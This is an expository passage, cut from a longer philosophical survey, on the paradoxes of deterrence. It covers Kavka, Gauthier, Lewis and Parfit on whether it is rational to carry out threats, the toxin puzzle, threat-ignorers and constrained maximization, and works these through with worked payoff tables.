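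Kavka answers four arguments he finds in Gauthier. One is that if retaliating were irrational, rational people could not form the intention to retaliate that they need for deterrence. Kavka replies that they could first make themselves less rational. Another is that we would have to call the same person both rational and irrational. Kavka sees no difficulty in this, since the person can be rational when setting out to acquire the intention and irrational when acting on it.

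Gauthier's third argument is that a rational person assesses whole plans instead of single acts. Kavka accepts that plans are useful, but thinks a rational person reconsiders them when the stakes are high and she has learned something important. N's government has learned that its threat has failed. Finally, Gauthier points out that rational people would do better if it were rational to retaliate. Kavka imagines an eccentric billionaire who gives fortunes to everyone with a certain irrational trait. It might be rational to try to acquire the trait, but this wouldn't make the trait or the acts it leads to rational.

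Mark Vorobej raised a different objection in *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986). As MacIntosh explains it, retaliation isn't justified even if we judge acts by dispositions. The best disposition for N's government before an attack is to retaliate, but after one it is to refrain, because being disposed to retaliate would now lose it 20 and deter nobody. Gauthier could answer that the government should stand by its earlier choice, since a disposition it would drop after an attack would not deter one. MacIntosh replies that the same problem applies to standing by earlier choices, because after the attack it is better not to be disposed to do that either. I find this hard to answer on Gauthier's behalf.

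Brams and Kilgour, who study deterrence with game theory, think Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if an earlier commitment guarantees retaliation. That would make N's government like A after she has given the priest her plough. But Gauthier wanted to show that retaliating could be a rational choice for someone still free to refrain. He gave up his 1984 view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994).

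### Lewis's reply

The philosopher David Lewis agreed with most of Gauthier's paper but rejected the inference that if an intention is rational, so is acting on it. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) holds that it can be rational to commit oneself to irrational behaviour. Gauthier had already considered this position in a conference version of his paper, which Lewis quotes, and replied that someone who accepts deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require".

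Lewis answers that forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, and that the first is right and the second would be wrong, even though the first may cause the second. Gauthier had explained that by calling an act irrational he meant that one should not perform it. Lewis uses the word the same way and still sees no inconsistency. Parfit also criticised the rejoinder.

The numbers for N support Lewis. The intention reduces the chance of an attack by 15 percentage points, an average gain of 15. It also brings a 5 per cent chance of losing a further 20 by retaliating, an average loss of 1. The government can accept this loss for the sake of deterrence without believing that retaliation would be worthwhile when the time came.

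In a footnote, Lewis raises a more difficult objection to his own view. To form an intention to retaliate, one has to acquire something that would motivate the act, not just mutter "I shall retaliate", and this something looks like a desire. But if N's government now desires to retaliate, retaliating seems rational after all. Lewis replies that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy one desire that doesn't fit with the rest.

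MacIntosh takes the objection further. He argues that it is rational for a person in this situation to change her preferences, and then rational to retaliate because she now prefers to. If so, changing her preferences has turned her threat into a warning. This rescues Gauthier's conclusion but leaves the usual view of rational action intact, since she is still doing what she most prefers.

Lewis also asks what we should think of the people who would launch the missiles. If deterrence really requires them to intend to retaliate, they have protected their country in the best way possible, but they are also ready to commit a pointless massacre. He calls such a person a strange mixture of good and evil. He sees no need for a single verdict, and suggests that anyone who believes in a last judgment can leave that to God.

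### Would anyone know that retaliation was pointless?

Lewis did not think the paradox applied to actual nuclear deterrence. He compared the paradox to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven other souls in exchange for yours. If you accept, you seem to be both a hero and a damned soul. Lewis thought a Christian should deny that the Devil has the power to make this offer.

He considers it just as far-fetched that a commander could know, after a nuclear attack, that retaliation would serve only vengeance. The commander would know that there had been many explosions, but not how much of the country would survive. The enemy might have unfired missiles that a counterattack could destroy, or a limited response might stop the war. Retaliation might be useless or the only way to save the country.

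Lewis therefore thinks that an intention to counterattack only if it seemed right would be frightening enough. He points out that a far smaller American arsenal had seemed sufficient to deter Stalin. He admits that the United States had plans for all-out attacks, but doesn't think they prove that anyone intended to carry them out. Kavka likewise notes that when retaliation would be so destructive, even a low probability of it can deter. In Ellsberg's terms, the attacker's critical risk is very small.

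If Lewis is right, N's government could manage with something closer to a warning. But his argument depends on the confusion of nuclear war, and with a burning barn A would know exactly what she was losing.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's "The Toxin Puzzle" (1983) removes the enemy. In the 1987 book's version, someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very sick for a day. They can tell what you intend, and they will pay you tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money.

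As in deterrence, the benefit comes from having the intention, and acting on it only does harm. But the intention to drink is unconditional. N's government may never have to decide whether to retaliate, whereas the person who intends to drink will certainly have to decide tomorrow afternoon whether to do it. There are also no innocent victims and no desire for revenge to complicate the case.

Kavka concludes that you can't intend to do what you know you will have no reason to do, at least if you remain fully rational. At midnight you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million dollars or not, and that drinking the toxin will make no difference to that. The money gives you an excellent reason to want the intention but no reason to drink. You also can't plan to change your mind after breakfast, because then you don't intend to drink.

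Kavka also uses the puzzle against Gauthier. Suppose you form the intention, perhaps by making yourself partly irrational, and the money arrives. If a rational intention made the intended act rational, it would now be rational to drink the toxin. Kavka thinks it surely would not be. A defender of Gauthier could accept this consequence and point out that people who think it rational to drink can collect the million, while Kavka's fully rational person can't. Kavka's story of the eccentric billionaire also answers this, because being paid for a way of thinking doesn't make it rational.

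Kroon agrees with Kavka that retaliating would be irrational, but denies that a person must be irrational in some way to intend it. He argues that a fully rational person can form and keep a deterrent intention while knowing that it would be irrational to carry it out.

The puzzle also assumes that the people offering the money never misread you. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, gives them an imperfect lie detector instead and cites estimates that real ones are right about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the detector is right 75 per cent of the time, whether you are sincere or lying. If you intend to drink and say so, you win $750,000 on average, and if you only pretend, $250,000. Having the intention is worth an extra $500,000, less whatever you would pay to avoid a day of sickness. If the detector did no better than chance, pretending would earn you just as much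 as being sincere, and you would never have to drink.

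## 1984: Parfit on who gains by fulfilling or ignoring threats

In Kavka's account of deterrence, one side changes its intentions and the other side reacts. Parfit considers the case where everyone can change theirs. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagines that cheap and accurate lie detectors have made us all transparent, a possibility he learnt to consider from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. He then asks which dispositions would be best for the people who have them.

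Parfit discusses promises before threats. According to the Self-interest Theory, the rational act is the one expected to be best for the agent, so if someone would be better off with a different disposition and can acquire it, he should. If a transparent person is never self-denying, nobody believes him when he makes a promise that would be worse for him to keep, and others leave him out of many useful agreements. He would do better to become trustworthy. Gauthier had argued from this that keeping such promises is rational. Parfit tests the argument by applying it to threats, and uses a story about a bomb on a desert island to show that acting on a useful disposition can still be irrational. His appendix "A World Without Deception" discusses who would gain from having these dispositions.

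### Parfit's definitions

Under Parfit's distinction, A's statement in the harvest example was a threat if burning the barn would be worse for both farmers, and a warning if it would be worse only for B. In Parfit's terms, a threat-fulfiller would always fulfil his threats, and a threat-ignorer always ignores threats, even when he knows that this will be worse for him.

Schelling (1980) distinguishes threats from warnings in almost the same way, but he asks what the speaker would prefer to do when the time came, while Parfit asks what would be worse for her. On Parfit's test, a fixed disposition to carry out threats doesn't turn them into warnings, because burning the barn would still be worse for A even if she were certain to do it.

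The two tests can disagree when the speaker is vengeful. Suppose A would rather see the barn burn than eat this winter. By Schelling's test, she is giving a warning. By Parfit's, the answer depends on what makes a person's life go better. He leaves open whether this is happiness, the fulfilment of desires, or having certain things that are good for everyone. If A would be hungry and miserable until spring, her statement is still a threat on the happiness view, but it may be a warning if her life goes better when she gets what she most wants.

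### What the exception covers

Parfit's threat-fulfiller is never self-denying except in carrying out her threats. She will carry out a threat even when she knows that doing so will be worse for her, but she will not make a threat if she believes that making it will be worse for her.

In the harvest example, A's disposition therefore settles only the last decision. When she considers whether to make the demand, she compares the outcomes as anyone else would, so she makes it only if she expects B to sign.

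If everyone heeds her threats, she never has to carry one out, so she may never do anything that is worse for her. She is still not a never self-denying person, because B signs only because she would burn the barn if he refused. A trustworthy person, by contrast, has to keep her promises when others rely on them, even when this is worse for her.

Parfit describes several uses for a disposition to fulfil threats. Someone might make only defensive threats, to protect herself from aggression. If a joint project can't go ahead without her, she might refuse to take part unless she gets the largest share. Worse people could threaten mutual destruction unless others become their slaves. A threat can work even if giving in leaves the victim only slightly better off than being punished would. For example, A could demand nine of ten sacks, because B would rather have one than none.

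Parfit's answer to threat-fulfillers is to become a threat-ignorer. If A can see that B would refuse, she won't threaten him. This protects B only because A still makes threats out of self-interest. If she also made them out of habit or spite, B would ignore them and she would regularly burn down the barn.

### Gains from changing alone

Parfit uses "the Status Quo" for the situation in which everyone is transparent and never self-denying. From there, a person could become trustworthy, a threat-fulfiller, a threat-ignorer, or some combination of these. What he gains depends on how many others have changed.

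A lone threat-fulfiller gains most, since everyone else will give in to him. He gains less as more people learn to ignore threats. A threat-ignorer gains nothing until there are threat-fulfillers about, and even then he only avoids falling below the Status Quo. Trustworthiness, by contrast, is most valuable when everyone else is trustworthy too. Parfit at first thought that a lone trustworthy person would gain nothing, but the philosopher Brad Hooker pointed out that an untrustworthy person might still do such a person a favour first, trusting him to return it.

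The harvest payoffs can illustrate the two dispositions that concern threats, though the numbers are not Parfit's. Suppose every farmer in a large village shares one barn with one neighbour and a second barn with another, and keeps 10 sacks in each. In one barn only she can demand six sacks from her neighbour, and in the other only her neighbour can demand six from her. At the Status Quo nobody can make a credible threat, so everyone has 20 sacks.

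Now some of the others become threat-fulfilling threat-ignorers, who have both dispositions. People occasionally forget whom they are dealing with, so one time in a hundred a threat-fulfiller makes her demand to a threat-ignorer. He refuses, and she burns the barn. A farmer can then expect these average totals:

| Her own disposition | No others have changed | Half have changed | All have changed |
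|---|---|---|---|
| Never self-denying | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Threat-fulfiller only | 26 | 19.95 | 13.9 |
| Threat-ignorer only | 20 | 19.95 | 19.9 |
| Both | 26 | 22.9 | 19.8 |

The lone threat-fulfiller's six extra sacks all come from a neighbour. Parfit points out that whenever a threat-fulfiller gains, someone else is made worse off, even if that is only the aggressor stopped by a defensive threat. Trustworthiness can bring gains without making anyone worse off, through agreements that produce something new, as in some co-operative forms of farming and industry.

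Parfit also remarks that a threat-ignorer could be a special kind of threat-fulfiller, one who has threatened to ignore other people's threats. Refusing A's demand is worse for both A and B, so B's announcing in advance that he will refuse counts as a threat. A threat-fulfiller can therefore become a threat-ignorer by announcing that he will ignore threats, provided that he does so before anyone threatens him. Parfit calls someone merely a threat-ignorer if this is the only threat he would fulfil.

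### Better for each, worse for all

Parfit claims that each person would probably do better to become a threat-fulfilling threat-ignorer, but that it might be worse for everyone if they all did. Both can be true if each person gains less from changing than he loses when everyone else changes.

In the village, a farmer who makes both changes ends up with about six more sacks than one who stays never self-denying, whether none, half or all of the others have changed. Yet once everyone has changed, each has 19.8 sacks instead of 20, because a barn occasionally burns. They no longer take one another's grain, since nobody would hand it over.

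This reasoning assumes that others won't copy the person who changes. If A's change caused everyone else to make the same change, everyone would get 19.8 sacks instead of 20, so she should stay as she is. Parfit thinks such copying is unlikely in a large population. In the village, A gains as long as fewer than about 97 per cent of the others copy her. But if there are only two farmers, or two superpowers, the reasoning fails if the other one copies the change.

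Parfit says that it could be better for each person to make both changes "whatever others do". Making both is better than making neither, but not always better than making just one. When all the others ignore threats, A can't gain by being a threat-fulfiller, and she may foolishly make a threat that she then has to carry out. Parfit accepts that it may be better for her to lose this disposition, and in the village she would gain a tenth of a sack by doing so. His final conclusion is more cautious than the appendix's opening. He says that in a world without deception, it would very probably be better for each person to become, and remain, a trustworthy threat-ignorer.

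Parfit gives a strong reason for remaining a threat-ignorer. In a world of threat-fulfillers, anyone could exploit a person who was still never self-denying. Most people might be too good-natured to do it, but a few would not be. It is less clear what would keep people ignoring threats if all the threat-fulfillers gave up their disposition. Nobody in the village would then gain by ignoring threats, so some farmers might lose the habit, and people would again gain by becoming threat-fulfillers.

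Parfit uses these differences to explain why people think morality requires trustworthiness but not the other two dispositions. Everyone would gain if everyone became trustworthy, but not if everyone became a threat-fulfilling threat-ignorer. He allows that if other people have sufficiently bad intentions, perhaps we ought to become transparent threat-fulfillers to deter them. And if people with bad intentions have already become threat-fulfillers, we could claim that we ought to become transparent threat-ignorers.

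### When a threat-fulfiller misjudges

Parfit recognises that each change carries a risk. A trustworthy person may do her share of an agreement with someone who turns out to be unable to do his. A threat-fulfiller may threaten a threat-ignorer, or a threat-ignorer may face a threat-fulfiller. Parfit thinks the last two risks would be small among transparent people, because threatening someone who will obviously refuse is clearly worse for the threatener. He assumes that people do what they believe will be worse for them only when they act on one of the three dispositions, and he admits that this may occasionally be false.

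The harvest payoffs, which are not Parfit's, illustrate how much error a threat-fulfiller can tolerate. She gains by threatening only if the chance of refusal is below 37.5 per cent. The limit is the same as for an A who has bound herself with a penalty, because she is just as certain to burn the barn after a refusal. She averages 15.2 sacks if the chance of refusal is 5 per cent, but 8 if it is 50 per cent, two fewer than if she had said nothing.

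But she doesn't have to make a threat. As long as she judges the chance of refusal correctly, she can keep quiet whenever it is too high, and then her disposition does her no harm. It hurts her when she thinks the chance is 10 per cent and it is really 50. A threat-fulfiller therefore needs to be good at predicting other people, as well as transparent to them.

The limit also depends on the size of the demand. If A asks for two sacks, she stands to gain 2 or lose 10, so the chance of refusal has to be below about 17 per cent. If she asks for nine, it only has to be below about 47 per cent. Ellsberg's blackmailer had a reason to keep his demand small, because a victim who doubted his threat would be more likely to meet a small demand. A transparent threat-fulfiller leaves B in no doubt, so she has less reason to ask for little.

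### The strong and the weak

Parfit thinks that if we all became transparent threat-fulfillers, people who are naturally weak might be better off. If no one is ever self-denying, the strong can exploit the weak with warnings, because harming a weak person who makes no concessions may not make the strong worse off.

Suppose a landowner can let his cattle into a smallholder's field at no cost to himself. He says he will do so unless the smallholder gives him four of the ten sacks the field will yield. The smallholder would rather have six sacks than none, so he agrees. The smallholder would gain nothing by becoming a threat-ignorer, because the landowner hasn't made a threat.

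The smallholder could gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller if he had a way to hurt the landowner. Suppose both of them keep their seed corn in the same shed. The smallholder can threaten to burn the shed if the cattle come into his field, although this would leave him with nothing to sow. If the landowner is never self-denying and can see that the smallholder means it, he will keep his cattle out. Parfit suggests that such gains may partly explain why the French general Pierre Gallois welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons. A weak country that could destroy both itself and a strong one might use credible defensive threats to avoid exploitation.

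Parfit warns that this protection would be insecure, because the strong could become transparent threat-ignorers. If the smallholder can see that the landowner will send in the cattle despite any threat to burn the shed, making the threat would only leave the smallholder worse off, so he goes back to handing over four sacks. A disposition to ignore threats can protect people from aggressors, but it is just as useful to an aggressor whose victims can defend themselves only with threats.

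### People who are partly opaque

As people are now, it is hard to convince others that one would fulfil or ignore threats at a great loss to oneself. Parfit considers the obvious method of doing so at a small loss and letting others draw their conclusions. But someone who is never self-denying might do the same. If A could win six sacks a year from her neighbours by appearing to be a threat-fulfiller, it might be worth burning an old cart to get the reputation. Her neighbours know this, so they learn little from the burnt cart about whether she would burn 10 sacks of her own grain.

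Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, says that a person who can deceive others would do best to appear disposed to fulfil their own threats and ignore other people's, while remaining self-interested. In the appendix he adds that merely appearing to be a threat-fulfiller would also be morally better than being one, most clearly in the case of nuclear deterrence. Kavka's government can't rely on this bluff, because its secrets may leak.

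Opacity creates another problem for threat-ignorers, who can lose more than their neighbours until there are enough of them to deter threats. Suppose that 30 per cent of the villagers ignore threats and that A, a known threat-fulfiller, can't tell which ones. The chance of refusal is below her limit of 37.5 per cent, so she makes her demand to whoever shares her barn. A threat-ignorer then loses all 10 of his sacks, while a neighbour who gives in keeps four. If the proportion of threat-ignorers rises to 40 per cent, A stops making demands and everyone keeps 10, including those who would have given in.

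If A can read people fairly well, a threat-ignorer's own disposition gives him more protection. Suppose that 30 per cent of the villagers ignore threats, and that A reads 80 per cent of each kind correctly and makes her demand only to those who seem likely to give in. A threat-ignorer then keeps all his grain four times out of five and loses it all the other time, so he averages 8 sacks, while someone who gives in averages 5.2. With these payoffs, ignoring threats is the better disposition only if A reads people correctly more than 62.5 per cent of the time. Parfit's case for becoming a threat-ignorer therefore depends on threat-fulfillers being able to recognise one, and becoming one among people who can't may be disastrous.

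### Who changes first

Parfit has each person consider what to do given the dispositions others have at the time. He says less about the order in which people change their dispositions, which can determine who exploits whom.

Suppose A has become a threat-fulfiller and has been taking six sacks a year from B. B considers becoming a threat-ignorer, because A would then stop. But while B still gives in to threats, A can make another by saying, "If you become someone who ignores threats, I will still demand the six sacks, and burn the barn when you refuse." B would now have nothing left if he changed, but he keeps four sacks if he doesn't, so he stays as he is.

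Parfit was aware of this possibility. In the desert-island story, he remarks that the slave-owner has foolishly failed to threaten to ignore any such change in his slave. The escape depends on this oversight, because the threat could have kept the slave from changing if the slave-owner had made it in time.

If B had already become a threat-ignorer, he would ignore the same words, and A, seeing this, wouldn't say them. This makes it more important to change early than the table of payoffs suggests. When nobody else has changed, a threat-ignorer and a never self-denying farmer both have 20 sacks, and Parfit says there is no advantage in being merely a threat-ignorer. But if a threat-fulfiller appears the next day, the threat-ignorer is already safe, while his neighbour may never get the chance to change. Later writers have studied such contests over timing as races to commit.

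B may also have a simpler defence, which is to refuse to share a barn with A if everyone can see that she is a threat-fulfiller. Parfit argues that people will exclude a transparent promise-breaker from their agreements, and they would have a similar reason to avoid someone who makes ruinous demands. Parfit's examples mostly concern people who can't leave, such as partners in a project that needs the threatener's help, or two people on an island. Where victims can choose whom they deal with, a lone threat-fulfiller may gain much less than six sacks a barn, and she may also lose ordinary trade.

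### Can a threat-ignorer recognise a threat?

A threat-ignorer who is otherwise never self-denying should heed warnings whenever that is better for him. If A has the merchant's offer, for instance, B can't discourage her by refusing and would only lose his last four sacks. He therefore needs to know whether burning the barn would really be worse for her.

A can also get around B's disposition if he heeds warnings. Once she has left her plough with the priest, burning the barn is no longer worse for her. Her statement is then a warning by Parfit's definition, and a B who ignores only threats will sign. To protect himself, he must also be disposed to refuse demands backed by a penalty that the speaker arranged for that purpose. He would then be judging A by the no-threat baseline rather than by her current payoffs.

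Transparency would help B, because if A cannot deceive anyone, he can ask her why she gave the priest her plough, or whether she went looking for the merchant. But the lie detector can reveal only what she knows about her own motives. She might have wanted both to sell the plot and to frighten B, and not know whether she would have looked for a buyer if she had not wanted to frighten him.

A different difficulty arises when two sides bargain over something neither has yet. Suppose A and B could dig a channel that would bring in 12 extra sacks, but neither can dig it alone. A says she won't dig unless she gets eight. This is a threat, because both would be worse off without the channel, and it is the kind Parfit mentions when he describes a threat-fulfiller demanding the largest share. If B ignores threats, he won't give way. But if he answers that he won't dig for less than six, he is also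 making a threat, because his refusal would be worse for both. So if A ignores threats too, she won't give way either.

When A demanded six sacks of B's own grain, B could ignore her by keeping what he had. But neither of them has the 12 sacks from the channel yet, so to ignore A's demand here, B needs some view of how they would have divided the grain if she hadn't made it. Parfit's definitions don't supply one.

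## 1984 to 2001: Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

A farmer who ignores threats may keep his grain for years and then meet a threat-fulfiller who mistakenly expects him to give in. He knows he will lose everything if he refuses her demand. David Gauthier held for a time that refusing would still be rational, because the farmer had good reason to become a threat-ignorer. He came to this view by thinking about promises. In a 1975 article, and at length in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that rational people keep fair agreements even when they would gain by breaking them.

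### Constrained maximization

Suppose A and B agree to clear each other's ditches on the same afternoon, each working where the other can't see. Gauthier's payoffs for such cases run from 0 to 1:

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | A 2/3, B 2/3 | A 0, B 1 |
| A breaks it | A 1, B 0 | A 1/3, B 1/3 |

A and B each get more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. Yet if both break it, they get 1/3 each instead of the 2/3 each they would get by keeping it. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

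A straightforward maximizer, in Gauthier's terms, always does what is best for himself, so he breaks the agreement. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with others who are similarly disposed, even when defecting would pay more. Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that she compares what she expects from cooperating with what she would get if nobody cooperated, not with what she would get by defecting. If A thinks that B will keep the agreement with probability x, keeping it is worth x × 2/3 to her. If x is above one half, this is more than the 1/3 she would get if nobody cooperated, so she clears the ditch. If she thinks B will probably break the agreement, she breaks it too.

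Among transparent people, constrained maximizers do better than straightforward maximizers. A straightforward maximizer gets 1/3 from everyone he meets, because people can see what he is like and won't cooperate with him. A constrained maximizer gets 2/3 with other constrained maximizers and 1/3 with everyone else, so her average is higher as long as the population includes others like her.

### How well people have to read one another

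Gauthier conceded that real people are at best translucent. His argument then depends, as Koons (1994) puts it, on others being more likely to take someone for a constrained maximizer if she really is one. Besides r, which is now the chance that a randomly chosen partner is a constrained maximizer, Gauthier needs two more probabilities:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
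- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her.

Everyone starts from the 1/3 that people get when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximizer gains another 1/3 when she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, which has a probability of r × p. She loses her 1/3 when a straightforward maximizer exploits her, which has a probability of (1 − r) × q. A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 when he exploits a constrained one, which has a probability of r × q. Constrained maximization therefore pays when

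r × p × 1/3 − (1 − r) × q × 1/3 > r × q × 2/3.

Multiplying by 3 and collecting the terms in q gives r × p > (r + 1) × q, or

p / q > (r + 1) / r.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, r is 1/2 and the right-hand side is 3, so successful recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation. Suppose p is 60 per cent. If q is 10 per cent, a constrained maximizer averages 0.42 and a straightforward maximizer 0.37. If q is 20 per cent, both average 0.40. If q is 30 per cent, the constrained maximizer averages 0.38 and the straightforward maximizer 0.43.

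*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) refines the model by allowing for accidental exploitation. This could happen if A recognises B as a constrained maximizer but B mistakes A for a straightforward one, so A clears B's ditch and B doesn't clear A's. A then gets 0 and B gets 1, an average of one half, which is more than they would average if neither had recognised the other.

To see how good people's judgement has to be, suppose that each person reads every partner correctly with the same probability, regardless of how the partner reads her. The last column of the table uses this assumption and includes such accidents. The assumption and the figures are not Franssen's.

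| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p / q must exceed | Each reading must be right more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 92% of the time |
| 25% | 5 | 83% of the time |
| 50% | 3 | 75% of the time |
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% of the time |

A constrained maximizer in a mostly selfish population has few chances to gain and many to lose, so she needs to be an excellent judge of character.

These calculations take r as given. Franssen argues that Gauthier's case therefore applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Mintoff describes a related inconsistency. Gauthier's people treat one another's choices as open when deciding whether to cooperate, but treat one another's dispositions as fixed when choosing their own. If p is three times q, each person does better as a constrained maximizer when more than half of the population are, and worse when fewer than half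 are. A population of straightforward maximizers could therefore stay that way indefinitely, even though everyone would gain if they all changed. Gauthier says that choosing a disposition is only a heuristic device and that what matters is whether the disposition maximizes utility, but whether it does still depends on what other people are like.

Mintoff also finds a gap in the transparent case. If A will cooperate only if she expects B to, and B only if he expects A to, each may wait for the other, because their dispositions don't determine what they expect. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers would be circular. Richmond Campbell suggested instead tying the definition to another visible trait, such as being ready to return cooperation when the other person has moved first.

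### From the disposition to the act

Suppose the condition on p and q holds, and A is standing at B's ditch with her spade. She could lie down under a tree instead, and B would not find out until he had cleared her ditch. On the Self-interest Theory, it is rational for her to lie down if she has nothing to fear afterwards. Gauthier thinks, as he did about retaliation, that it is rational for her to dig because the disposition she would be acting on is rational.

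Darwall (2022) stresses that Gauthier considers constrained maximization the correct theory of rational conduct, and not just the one it is rational to dispose oneself to believe. This claim is stronger than saying that people do well to believe they should keep such agreements.

### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit's main counterexample, in *Reasons and Persons*, has two parts, "My Slavery" and "How I End My Slavery". Two people share a desert island. Both are transparent, and neither is ever self-denying until one becomes a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the other man to work for him by regularly threatening to explode it. Killing him would not help, because the bomb will go off by itself unless he keeps dialling a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he must leave the slave a life worth living, since otherwise the slave would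 have no reason to give in.

The slave can escape by becoming a transparent threat-ignorer. The risk of another threat is small and the benefit is enormous, so by the Self-interest Theory it is rational for him to change. Parfit assumes that the slave can change only by coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. The theory therefore gives him a reason to make himself believe this.

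He makes both changes, and they free him. Then the owner has a memory lapse. He wants a coconut the other man has just picked and repeats his standard threat to blow them both up. The freed man knows the owner will carry it out. He acts on his new belief and keeps the coconut, and the explosion kills them both.

Parfit thinks that keeping the coconut was irrational, because it was disastrous for the man and better for no one. One might call him "rationally irrational", since it had been rational for him to acquire the belief he acted on. But Parfit denies that this makes the belief correct. If he is right, the benefits of believing that one should keep promises can't show that keeping them is rational either.

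In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier considered the story and accepted the conclusion that Parfit found absurd. "We are unmoved," he wrote.

### The robber and the drug

Parfit's other example, which he calls Schelling's Case, involves a temporary disposition. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. If he takes it, the robber will see that threats are pointless. The man will also be unable to call the police, so the robber will have less reason to kill anyone.

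Taking the drug is rational. Under its influence, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. By Gauthier's standard these acts are rational too, because they come from a disposition that is, for the moment, very good for him to have.

Gauthier replied in *Reading Parfit* (1997), edited by Jonathan Dancy. He argued that the crazy acts are good for the man because they persuade the robber, so any theory should count them as rational. Parfit answers with a version of the story in which the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the beating and burning do no good. Gauthier's view still counts them as rational, even if the man does them because he believes they are irrational. It wouldn't count killing the children as rational, because the man would then lose more than he had gained from the drug. Parfit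 contrasts this view with Hume, who at least required people to be trying to achieve their aims.

### When does the disposition have to be useful?

In "Bombs and Coconuts", which he finished in 1994 and published in 2001, Parfit asks exactly when a disposition has to benefit someone for his acts to inherit its rationality. Gauthier had begun with this principle:

(A) If someone acquired a disposition because he reasonably believed that it would make his life go better, it is rational for him to act on it.

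This is the principle that required the freed man to keep the coconut. In *Reading Parfit*, Gauthier replaced it with a more cautious one:

(B) If someone has reason to believe that acquiring a disposition made his life go better, it is rational for him to act on it.

The freed man fails this test. The owner's fatal threat gives him reason to think that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake, so he no longer has to keep ignoring threats.

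Parfit then supposes that the man would have died earlier if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because he would have obeyed a fatal order. In that case the disposition has made his life better on the whole, even though it is about to kill him. (B) therefore implies that he should keep the coconut and die. Parfit sees the appeal of such loyalty in the case of promises, since someone who has gained from others' trust may think she should keep her word even after it has become a burden. But the freed man owes nobody anything for having ignored threats, and it is hard to see why he should die for a disposition because it once saved him.

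If giving up the coconut meant returning to slavery, death might hardly be worse for the man, so Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. It would now be rational for him to lose his disposition if he could. Parfit argues that Gauthier has to agree, because a tendency to drop dispositions once they become disastrous would itself be beneficial, and Gauthier's theory therefore supports acting on that tendency. But if it would be irrational for the man to keep his disposition, Parfit sees no reason why acting on it should still be rational.

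Perhaps the man should have chosen a less crude disposition and resolved to ignore threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous. Gauthier pointed out that any exception might have made the disposition less valuable. An owner who could see the exception could get his way by making his threats terrible enough. Parfit adds that Gauthier would have to allow similar exceptions to trustworthiness, and these would undermine his defence of promise-keeping.

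A third principle avoids the trouble with the coconut:

(C) If someone has reason to believe that having a disposition is making his life go better, it is rational for him to act on that disposition.

The man on the beach no longer benefits from ignoring threats, so (C) doesn't imply that it would be rational for him to die. (C) also fits what Gauthier said about the drug, which is useful only while the robber is in the house. But requiring the disposition to be useful at the time of the act causes a problem in the case of B's ditch. Being trustworthy was good for A while she and B were making their agreement. Now that B has set off with his spade, she would do better to stop being trustworthy for an afternoon, and (C) implies that it would be rational for her to act as a self-interested person would. Parfit allows that Gauthier's argument may still work where someone is negotiating a new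 agreement while she carries out an old one. But it fails for promises that she can break secretly and quickly.

| Would the principle make it rational to act on the disposition? | (A) | (B) | (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the threat over the coconut | Yes | No | No |
| The same, if the disposition once saved the man's life | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeping a promise one could secretly break, if trustworthiness has paid on the whole | Yes | Yes | No |
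| The drugged man's crazy acts during the robbery | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any of the three principles that supports keeping secret promises also supports dying over a coconut in at least one version of the story. Gauthier would need a difference between promises and threats that doesn't depend on how useful the dispositions are. By then he was working on one in *Assure and Threaten*.

He might say instead that a truly trustworthy person can't break her promise, so it can hardly be true that she ought to. Parfit tests this with a freed man who wants to hand over the coconut but can't bring himself to. The strength of his disposition may protect him from some kinds of criticism, but nobody would say that it makes his death rational. Gauthier had also accepted, when he gave up (A), that being unable to overcome a disposition does not make acting on it rational.

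Gauthier also weakened his assumption about translucency. In *Reading Parfit*, he no longer claimed that people could not deceive one another. He suggested that being able to promise sincerely may bring benefits that outweigh what one loses by keeping promises one could have got away with breaking. Parfit asks what these benefits are, if an insincere promise would be just as convincing. A clear conscience is one, but Parfit doubts that it is enough. In terms of the condition above, a perfect deceiver would lose nothing by being a straightforward maximizer, because constrained maximizers would cooperate with him as readily as with one another.

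### Useful beliefs and true ones

Gauthier's early argument for his theory started from the Self-interest Theory, which he wanted to replace. He claimed that people who believe his theory will do better, because others will trust them. The Self-interest Theory therefore implies that it is rational for them to believe his theory, and he concluded that his theory is the true one.

Shelly Kagan pointed out in a letter to Parfit that the argument fails whether or not the Self-interest Theory is true. The two theories contradict each other, so if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's must be false. If the Self-interest Theory is false, Gauthier's might be true, but it gains no support from the fact that a false theory recommends believing it.

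Gauthier later dropped the first step and argued directly that people should accept his view because they will be better off if they do. Parfit replies that this gives them only a practical reason to believe it, as a reward would for believing that the Earth is flat. Gauthier has not supplied the other kind of reason, which is evidence that the view is true. To infer its truth from the benefits of believing it, he would need the principle that if it is in our interests to believe certain acts rational, they are rational.

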